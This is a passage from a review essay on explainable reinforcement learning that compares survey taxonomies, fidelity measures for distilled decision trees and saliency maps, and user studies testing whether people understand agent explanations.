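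A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, of which the agent normally took the short one. They then altered the network's numbers for selected squares:

g′ = g + wₖ.

On the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction that led along it. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box. With weights from untrained probes, the figures were 28% to 34% for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

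Two studies of closely related networks support these findings. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. Without using probes, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found that many of the network's channels (each channel holds one number per square) directly represent movement in one or more directions. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

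None of the four surveys includes this work, so the next table gives its most plausible classifications. The table lists the agent's plan for one board and the general finding about how the agent plans as separate explanations.

| Scheme | Plan decoded from one board | Finding that the agent searches from boxes and targets |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Post-hoc, local | Post-hoc, global |
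| Alharin and colleagues | Post-hoc, local, image | Post-hoc, global, text |
| Milani and colleagues | Learning process and MDP | Policy level |
| Saulières | Action, expected outcomes | Policy, visual analysis |

The probes are easy to classify as post-hoc because they leave the network unchanged, but their scope is harder to classify. A plan for one board covers dozens of future moves, so Alharin and colleagues could call it local only because their definition allows for a "group of actions". Milani and colleagues and Saulières would probably group it with the work of Yau and colleagues, whose agent shows where it expects to go after an action. The general finding would fit well in Qing and colleagues' "agent model" category.

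These labels leave out what is most distinctive about the work. Bush and colleagues read the plan from the network's own activity and showed that changing the plan changed what the agent did. They say they avoided saliency maps because the conclusions can depend on subjective interpretation, and example-based methods such as summaries because these don't examine the inside of the network. None of the four schemes has a criterion for either difference, so a plan guessed from the agent's past games would get nearly the same labels as one that had passed the test with the long route.

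The later Sokoban work is even harder to classify. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights that extend a path from one square to the next and multiplied them by 1.4. The agent could then solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This used an explanation to change the agent's behaviour, and its success is evidence for the explanation. The work isn't post-hoc in Alharin and colleagues' sense, because it altered the network, but it also doesn't fit their combined type, in which the purpose is to make the network more readable.

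### Speith's three remedies

Surveys of research on classifiers conflict in much the same way as those in reinforcement learning. Speith compared where different surveys had put seven popular methods and found that some of the conflicts were only differences in wording. One survey put LIME under "surrogate models" and another put it under "explanation by simplification", but the two labels mean the same thing. The surveys did disagree in substance about DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which both measure how much each input matters. One described DeepLIFT as based on perturbation and integrated gradients as based on gradients, and another had them the other way round.

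Methods that test for human concepts inside a network are also hard to classify. The best known, TCAV, measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a class such as zebras. One survey called it a concept model, while another called it a meta-explanation, meaning an explanation built from other explanations. Bush and colleagues' approach belongs to the same family, so the difficulty of classifying it isn't limited to methods for agents.

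Speith traces many of the conflicts to four ways of building a classification. Some surveys sort methods by how they work, some by what they produce, some by general distinctions such as local and global, and some by a mixture of these. He is especially wary of mixtures that treat "local explanation" and "visual explanation" as mutually exclusive, because a heatmap of a single image is both local and visual.

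One of his three proposed remedies is a combined taxonomy that keeps the general distinctions and adds separate entries for how a method works, what it produces and in what format. A method may have several values for the same criterion, so surveys could record both scopes for Hayes and Shah's system and for Zahavy and colleagues' maps, which would resolve those conflicts. The taxonomy would also help with VIPER, since "surrogate" would describe what the method produces and leave its other labels open. But VIPER would still have to be classified as intrinsic or post-hoc, and allowing both labels without specifying when each applies would only hide the disagreement. The taxonomy also could not settle the dispute over Shu and colleagues' agent until everyone agreed on whether a readable policy can be local.

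The combined taxonomy was also designed for machine learning in general, so it has no categories for rewards or sequences of actions. Speith intends people to add criteria as needed, and a survey of agents could add the target of the explanation. To cover the Sokoban work, the taxonomy would need another criterion, such as whether anyone had tested the explanation by intervening in the network.

Speith's second proposal, a searchable database that classifies all methods by the same criteria, would be the best remedy for mistakes. If an entry recorded that Hein and colleagues' formulas don't imitate a network, somebody would probably notice that "post-hoc" looked wrong. Separate entries for Madumal and colleagues' two papers would remove that conflict. A database could still repeat the main problem if each algorithm had only one entry. VIPER would need at least two, one for a tree that drives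 and one for a tree that explains a network. Interestingness elements would need one for the single element and one for the collection.

The third is a decision tree of questions that a developer or researcher might ask when choosing a method. (The tree is a guide for people, not a policy.) Speith suggests that an early question could be whether a system already exists and needs explaining, or a new one is being designed to be explainable from the start. This is close to asking which policy will be deployed. An engineer who intends to keep the network would reach VIPER as a way to explain it, and one who is willing to replace the network would reach VIPER as a way to obtain a readable controller. Speith explicitly allows the same method to appear at several points in the tree, so neither engineer has to settle on a single classification for VIPER.

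Such a guide would be less useful for counting intrinsic methods, because VIPER would appear in both branches. Speith didn't build the database or test any of the three proposals with users, so how well they would work in practice is unknown. But the conflicts among these surveys would be much easier to resolve if each entry in an ordinary table also named the deployed policy and the output that the label describes.

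## Whether an explanation must match the policy

Authors disagree about what to call a tree that misdescribes the network in control, like the one that would steer left in fog. Some would say it doesn't explain the network at all. Erasmus and colleagues, for instance, expect an explanation to be accurate, and Gilpin and colleagues call a model explainable only if descriptions of it are both complete and understandable. Others would call the tree a poor explanation, or a simplification that is good enough most of the time.

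Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, come closest to the last view, but they add that anyone who receives an approximation of a network has to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where nobody has checked. For the tree, these might be clear weather, fog and snow, respectively. The paper compares surrogates and other approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which remains useful because engineers know that it works for everyday engineering and fails at very large and very small scales.

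An approximation may mislead someone who doesn't know its limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they hold. They also objected to calling these approximate models "explanations", since the word suggests reliable knowledge of how the network works. So even people who accept a simplification need to measure how well it matches the policy.

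### Agreement depends on the states

For a surrogate, the usual measure of fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the policy. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use this formula, written here for a tree:

F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{π_tree(s) = π(s)}

S is a sample of states, |S| is the number of states in it, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't.

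Measured fidelity depends heavily on which states are sampled. Suppose engineers record 100 states from a journey by the invented car, and a tree agrees with the network in 97 of them, so its fidelity is 97%. In the other three, a vehicle has stopped ahead. The network steers left, but the tree would go straight and crash, which ends the episode. If the engineers had sampled only the ten states with a vehicle close ahead, including these three, the tree's fidelity would have been 70%. On the other 90 states, it would have been 100%.

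A second tree disagrees with the network in 20 states, all on empty road, and in each one its choice is worth only 0.5 points less than the network's. Its fidelity is 80%, but it would complete the journey with nearly the full reward. If the penalty for a crash is 50 points, the losses V(s) − Q(s,b) that VIPER uses add up to 3 × 50 = 150 for the first tree and 20 × 0.5 = 10 for the second.

Fidelity can also be high because the policy usually takes the same action. If the network goes straight in 90 of the 100 states, the rule "always go straight" has 90% fidelity. Qian and colleagues found an extreme case, a Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly, and they rightly treat this result as uninformative.

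The sample usually comes from states that the network visits, but a surrogate in control may reach other states. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched the forces that a network applied to balance a pole when both received the same recorded states. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing in opposite directions, while the network had pushed smoothly.

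A heatmap doesn't choose actions, so its fidelity has to be tested differently from a tree's, and the two scores are not comparable. Cheng and colleagues describe a common test for heatmaps, which removes the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and measures how much worse the agent performs. Removing the unmarked ones should make little difference.

### Agreement and reward in distilled policies

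Alharin and colleagues argue that fidelity matters more for post-hoc methods and task performance more for intrinsic ones. This is right as long as the labels "post-hoc" and "intrinsic" depend on which policy is in use. Alharin and colleagues add that a local explanation has to be faithful only in the region it is meant to cover, which is close to the condition Mittelstadt and colleagues set.

Recent experiments show how far agreement and reward can diverge. Qian and colleagues ran trained agents for 1,000 episodes per environment and fitted three kinds of surrogate to the recorded states and actions. (In an earlier version of the method, described in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) fitted their Ms. Pac-Man surrogates to only 36 states, chosen because they lay on the boundary between two actions.) One environment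 was LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently, and one of the agents trained on it was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns Q-values.

| Surrogate for the LunarLander Q-network | Same action as the network | Reward, as a share of the network's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Logistic regression scores each action with a weighted sum of the features, and here the surrogate takes the action with the highest score. It agreed with the network less often than the tree did but earned more than four times as much reward. The network was one of the weaker agents in the study, so a surrogate could outperform it. In the game RoadRunner, by contrast, the trees earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the reward of the two agents for which the comparison was informative.

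Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a policy to replace the network, but not for explaining the network. A surrogate that earns twice the reward must act differently in situations that affect the reward, so an engineer who studies a surrogate that lands well could easily miss why the network lands badly. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* also reports that a LunarLander tree did much better than the network it imitated, possibly because the network was overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better.

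Another approach considers how much reward each mismatch loses. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* divides the states into regions with a linear formula for each, then uses the network's Q-values to find where the formulas choose poor actions and adds more formulas there. In a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, about 56 formulas scored 154.8 points, compared with the network's 161.8. Adding formulas at random gave 160.8 points but required 152 formulas. Using the Q-values therefore made the surrogate much smaller but did not improve its score. The paper doesn't report how often the formulas and the network choose the same action, so these results only show how well the formulas land the spacecraft.

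Even high agreement may not be enough when the networks stay in control. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the policies of teams of five to seven simulated drones into trees, then used verification software to calculate how likely the trees were to cause collisions and other failures. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 state-action pairs kept out of training. But an episode can last 200 steps, and if they disagreed on 2.1% of those, the trees and networks would choose different moves about four times per drone.

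The software put the probability of a collision at 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Since a single different move could cause a collision, the 97.9% agreement rate couldn't show that the networks were equally safe. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks as well. The networks' safety figures differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. These simulation results are much better evidence about the networks than the agreement rate, but they are not a proof.

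### Testing what people infer from saliency maps

A saliency map can be accurate even when people's interpretation of it is false. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence, spread across 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with a further experiment. Some were hard to test. For example, Atrey and colleagues couldn't see how anyone could disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver and mistaken it for an enemy.

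They then tested three hypotheses of their own, based on patterns they saw in saliency maps. Blurring part of a frame can create an image that the game would never produce, so they changed the game itself, using versions of Atari games that let researchers set the position of every object. They trained agents to play two games and made three kinds of saliency map, including the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues.

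In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The maps highlighted a tunnel that the agent had opened in the wall, which seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways, but it became fainter when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so it couldn't show that the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

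The other game was Amidar, in which the player must cover a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the brightness of the score followed much the same course each time. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness were only 0.04 to 0.27. The score affected the agent, but its brightness was a poor indicator of how much.

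Enemies also seemed brighter when they were near the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, this pattern held weakly for some enemies and not for others. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and brightness almost disappeared, ranging from −0.06 to 0.04.

They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't show that they are true. The experiments covered two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong. They do show that checking the heatmap alone isn't enough, because the maps correctly recorded how much the output changed and the errors came from what people inferred. Some later researchers have also tested their inferences. Bush and colleagues, for example, changed the plan they had decoded from their Sokoban agent and checked that the agent took the other route.

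### Different tests, different rankings

Newer tests have compared the heatmaps themselves, along with other ways of rating features. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated seven methods that score how important each feature of a state is to an agent's choice. It used four measures of fidelity, two of which replace features with zeros and check whether the policy still chooses the same action. The action should usually change when the important features are zeroed and stay the same when the unimportant ones are. The other two add a little noise to the features and record how far the output moves. A fifth measure tests stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the state changes slightly.

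The next table gives the cart-pole results for three of the methods. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual state.

| Measure | TabularSHAP | Integrated gradients | Perturbation saliency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same action without important features (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.260 | 0.556 |
| Same action without unimportant features (higher is better) | 0.960 | 0.837 | 0.574 |
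| Output change from noise in important features (higher is better) | 0.452 | 0.654 | 0.411 |
| Output change from noise in unimportant features (lower is better) | 0.522 | 0.311 | 0.569 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 30.7 | 13.7 | 54.7 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed, ranked first of the seven methods on both measures that remove features, but sixth and fifth on the two that add noise. They attribute the low ranks to the noise, whose effects are hard to predict. Replacing features with zeros is also a problem, because zero can be a meaningful value. In cart-pole, for example, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright. Neither pair of measures is clearly the right one, so these results don't identify a single most faithful method.

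Perturbation saliency did badly on all five measures in cart-pole, and Xiong and colleagues found perturbation-based methods generally weaker than gradient-based ones. These results are another reason to be cautious about the maps that Atrey and colleagues examined. But a stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the policy. A method that produced the same heatmap for every state would be perfectly stable but useless, and if a policy changes its choice abruptly, a faithful explanation should change abruptly too.

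TabularSHAP trains a large set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees, without examining the agent's network. Someone who required an explanation to describe the policy directly would have to reject it, but it has helped engineers find a real fault. Computer-controlled players in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* kept making an extra attack before using a certain skill. TabularSHAP indicated that they didn't use the skill sooner because the game had marked it as unavailable. The engineers found a bug that made the game treat these players as if they had left the ground after an attack. Once the bug was fixed, the players learned the correct sequence. Mittelstadt and colleagues think experts can use approximations in this way, and the engineers didn't have to take this one on trust because they could check the game's code.

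### Fidelity and trust

Most passengers can't check the system's code, but they might still distrust an explanation that doesn't match the system. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested this with classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or not. They recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid answers, and assigned each person to one of nine conditions. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it came with no explanation, a faithful one that highlighted the four words that most influenced its label, or an unfaithful one that highlighted four words at random.

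Each person labelled 15 tweets alone and then again after seeing the classifier's answers. They also rated their trust in it in a questionnaire, with these average scores out of 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the fidelity of its explanations did. Unfaithful explanations reduced trust in the middle classifier, and Alharin and colleagues cite this result when they write that low fidelity can decrease trust. For the best classifier, faithful and unfaithful explanations reduced trust equally.

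More worryingly, faithful explanations can make people more willing to accept a system's mistakes. People who had labelled a tweet correctly switched to the best classifier's wrong answer 36% of the time when they saw faithful explanations, 17% with unfaithful ones and 6% with none. These percentages are uncertain, because the best classifier made at most about one mistake per person and there were only about 32 people in each condition. Papenmeier and colleagues also call this measure ambiguous.

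The unfaithful explanations were also random words, which people can often recognise as nonsense. Papenmeier and colleagues didn't test the explanations that critics worry about most, which are plausible but false, such as a fluent rationale for a move that the agent made because of a fault. The study is also from 2019 and didn't involve agents. Qian and colleagues' user study did, but all 50 participants saw the same Ms. Pac-Man tree, so it can't show whether fidelity affects trust.

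### Reserving the word for faithful outputs

One could reserve the word "explanation" for outputs that have passed a fidelity test. The main benefit would be that readers could no longer mistake an untested heatmap or tree for established knowledge. Nearly all the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected would have needed an experiment first.

The rule would be hard to apply, though, because somebody would have to choose the test, the states and the pass mark. TabularSHAP's results for cart-pole look excellent on one kind of test and mediocre on another. With a pass mark of 95%, the hypothetical tree that crashes into stopped vehicles would count as an explanation, but the one that makes 20 harmless errors would not. A tree that passed in clear weather might also fail in fog, and would then no longer count as an explanation.

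Some outputs don't fit tests of whether an explanation matches the policy. Every frame of a HIGHLIGHTS clip shows something the agent really did, but the clips may give a misleading impression of the rest of its behaviour. If explanations had to match the policy, most rationales would no longer count as explanations, though their designers may never have intended them to give causes. Some deliberate simplifications might not count either. Alharin and colleagues report that Vasic and colleagues combined several specialised trees but used only one for each decision because that is easier to understand, although it lowers fidelity.

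Researchers would also need a new word for every output that failed. It is simpler to call any output an "explanation", good or bad, and to state its fidelity separately. A claim of fidelity should specify the policy, the measure and the states, and for a surrogate, the reward it earns when it acts. "The tree agrees with the network in 97 of 100 recorded states, and the three exceptions involve stopped vehicles" is more useful to an engineer than "97% fidelity".

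## Whether a method can be called interpretable without testing readers

Alharin and colleagues call decision trees "inherently interpretable". But they also say that VIPER's trees, which they say have up to 1,000 nodes, are hard for people to understand, and that Liu and colleagues' trees, with hundreds to thousands of nodes, are hard to visualise. These statements are compatible only if "interpretable" describes a kind of model, whether or not anyone can follow a particular example of it.

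On this view, interpretability is a property of the model, and a researcher can recognize it from the model's form or size. Saulières, for instance, calls a policy inherently understandable when it is "interpretable by its form", as with a set of rules or an equation. Milani and colleagues give small decision trees as their example, so for them size matters too, but they don't say how small a tree has to be.

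The opposing view is that interpretability is a relation between an output and a reader, and that only an experiment can establish it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They accept researchers' intuitions about which models are interpretable as reasonable, but argue that they can't show whether all such models are equally interpretable or whether every application needs the same kind of interpretability.

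### Size as a stand-in for the reader

Size has practical advantages as a measure of interpretability. A computer can count a tree's nodes almost instantly, and anyone who repeats the count will get the same answer. An algorithm can also use the count during training. CQI, for example, would be unworkable if people had to read the tree after each new node.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, argue that user studies cost too much for large comparisons, and they use two measurements instead. They use the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the work of calculating one action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it. Both measurements are based on Lipton's idea of simulatability.

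These measurements can differ greatly for the same tree, so the number of nodes alone doesn't show how much a particular reader has to read. In a balanced tree of 1,023 nodes, 511 nodes are tests and 512 are actions, but each decision passes through only nine tests. A passenger who wants to know why the car moved left could follow those nine, whereas an inspector who has to approve the whole policy would have to read all 511.

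Kohler and colleagues compare policies of different types by rewriting each one as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. They produced about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, by imitating trained networks. On simple control tasks, trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by time. When measured by size, some networks were more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters.

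Kohler and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read their 40,000 policies. They consider their measurements validated partly because earlier user studies had found trees easier to understand than models made of equations. That finding supports their measurement of time, but their measurement of size sometimes favours networks. In those cases they rely on Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree.

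Neither measurement reflects what the parts of a policy mean to the reader. Suppose two trees for the invented car each have 15 nodes. One tests the distance to the van, and the other tests unnamed combinations of sensor readings. Their sizes and running times could be almost the same, but a passenger could follow only the first. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks", and suggest that their form and organisation may matter as well as their number.

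Sizes are also hard to compare across papers. Alharin and colleagues warn that node counts from different methods aren't directly comparable, because researchers tested the methods on different problems. Some papers don't give a count. Brown and Petrik, for example, combined several trees partly for interpretability, but reported only how much reward the trees earned. Size is even less useful for post-hoc methods, since a clear heatmap and a confusing one can take up the same number of bytes.

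Another option is to use a language model instead of a human reader. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) give one model a policy written as a program and ask it to explain the policy in ordinary language. A second model then tries to reconstruct the program from the explanation. The resulting score consistently ranked deliberately obscured programs below the originals. It depends more on the program's meaning than a byte count does, but a program that no passenger could follow might still score highly if the first model reads code well.

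### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, which the table applies to the invented car.

| Level | Readers | Task | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | A real task, or part of one | Safety engineers look for faults before the car goes on the road |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict whether the car will steer left |
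| Functionally grounded | None | A measurement | A computer counts the nodes in the tree |

They accept measurements such as size, and consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. They also allow them when a method is still immature or when an experiment would be unethical. They ask that the evaluation match the claim. An engineer who has found a way to grow smaller trees can report that the trees are smaller, but needs evidence that smaller trees of this kind help passengers before claiming that passengers will understand the car better.

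### Experiments with readers

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward decomposition on 124 people, none of whom were computer science students or had taken a course in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four parts of a map at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for six types of reward, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each point, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

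Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

The bars also helped eight people find a real fault in the agent. It predicted exaggerated penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies, because it had learned its Q-values while exploring, when it sometimes attacked allies at random. Nobody noticed this fault without having seen the bars.

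The results for prediction were much less encouraging. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately and the control group most accurately. At one of these, a member of the control group correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations struggled to take everything into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, and the other three groups did so ten times in total. At another decision point, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong.

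The same pair of explanations therefore helped people describe the agent but sometimes made them worse at predicting it. Calling the pair "interpretable" without naming the task would hide this difference.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, found a clearer benefit for prediction. Their method for answering questions about a StarCraft II agent starts with a hand-drawn graph of which game variables affect which others, and learns the strength of each effect while the agent trains. They recruited 120 people online, 30 for each of four conditions, to watch the agent play. The participants later watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

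| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---:|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations were significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed version was not significantly better than either. Judging by the averages when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", people with causal explanations predicted about 68% of the actions correctly, compared with 53% for people without explanations.

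In a separate test without people, a computer used the causal model to predict 94.7% of the agent's actions. The percentages from the two tests aren't directly comparable because the tests used different situations. But even when a model predicts the agent well, people who read the model may not be able to.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each by choosing one of the four goals, so guessing at random would give 25% accuracy. Participants also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

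| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map made with SARFA | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the videos led to accuracy well above chance for every goal. The reward forecasts worked well for the agent trying to lose a life, probably because its rewards were the only negative ones, so people could identify the goal from the minus sign. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People seem to have had their own ideas about which parts of the screen would matter for each goal, and these didn't match the parts that influenced the network.

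This test favoured explanations of long-term behaviour. SARFA explains only the next action, so its result doesn't show that the maps would be useless for finding out why an agent turned left. Towers had also helped to develop the two methods that did best. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that they should have checked whether people were still paying attention later in the survey.

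### Performance and the feeling of understanding

Many researchers ask people how satisfied or confident they feel, which is easier than designing a task with right and wrong answers. In Towers and colleagues' study, these ratings were a poor guide to performance. People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly for understanding as the video, but they identified the goal far less often from the sentence. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right in only 10 of 48 cases. The reward forecasts had the lowest ratings, but people using them had the second-highest accuracy.

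Madumal and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Causal explanations improved people's predictions, but people who received them did not rate their own understanding or their trust in the agent significantly higher than the other groups did. The average ratings did lean towards causal explanations, and with only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the understanding ratings alone would have provided little evidence of a benefit.

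Like Gilpin and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too much on human evaluation can reward persuasive explanations, and Qing and colleagues add that human judgements may be biased. These are good reasons to distrust ratings, but they count less against tests of performance. If an explanation persuades passengers that the car always slows down near a van when it doesn't, they will make bad predictions. But people can also predict an agent by guesswork, as Anderson and colleagues' control group sometimes did, so good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful, and fidelity has to be tested separately.

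Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend choosing a test to suit the explanation's audience and purpose. People might predict an agent's next action or its goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. Each test is unsuitable for some explanations. A prediction test, for example, is pointless if the explanation already states the next action. Gyevnar and Towers would also keep the ratings, partly because they may show whether people are willing to use an explanation. They also recommend including a group that sees no explanation. Anderson and colleagues needed such a group to discover that explanations sometimes made predictions worse.

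### How often researchers test readers

User studies are uncommon in explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières found that 55 of 238 works, or 23%, included a user study of the proposed method. Towers and colleagues report a similar proportion, 16 of 74 papers, from a later survey by Milani and colleagues.

The proportion seems to be much lower in explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched for papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Of the 18,254 they found, 128 (0.7%) included a human study. But a keyword search also finds papers that don't propose a method for explaining anything, so the 30-fold difference between this figure and Saulières's isn't a reliable measure of how much more often reinforcement learning researchers test their methods with people.

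In the other 183 works in Saulières's count, which did not test their methods on readers, "interpretable" usually means that the output has a form researchers expect people to understand. That expectation may be correct, and no study is needed to establish that an engineer can trace the three-node tree for the cart-pole. It is much less safe to assume that people will understand a tree of 1,000 nodes, or a heatmap that they have to connect to an agent's goal.

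The methods in the 55 works with user studies can't all be called interpretable either. A study may have collected only ratings or found no benefit. A good result applies only to the people and task tested. None of the three experiments above tested whether experts could decide if a policy was safe to deploy.

### Recording the reader and the task

If interpretability depends on the reader and the task, an engineer can't use a classification that leaves both out to judge whether a method will help. The engineer would learn from the label "intrinsic, global" that VIPER produces a tree describing the whole policy, but not whether a safety inspector could find a fault in it.

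An obvious objection is that recording every reader and task would make classifications unmanageable. If a survey considered Langer and colleagues' five groups of people and only four tasks, every method would need 20 entries, and Saulières's 238 works would need 4,760. Most would be blank, and filling them would take thousands of experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a similar table of methods and real-world tasks, and acknowledged that it would be expensive because each cell would require an evaluation in a real application.

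This is a good argument against using readers and tasks as categories, but a survey could still record the tests that researchers have already done. It could add one column stating who read the explanations, what they had to do and how well they did it, or "not tested". For Anderson and colleagues' combined explanations, the entry might be "people without AI training; better descriptions than with no explanation, but worse predictions at some points". For Saulières's 238 works, 183 entries would be "not tested".

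The column would be of little use for sorting methods, because few studies use both the same task and the same type of reader. Surveys would still need to group methods by form and target. They could also keep reporting size, as long as they treated "a tree of 1,000 nodes" as a description of the tree and not as evidence that anyone had understood it.
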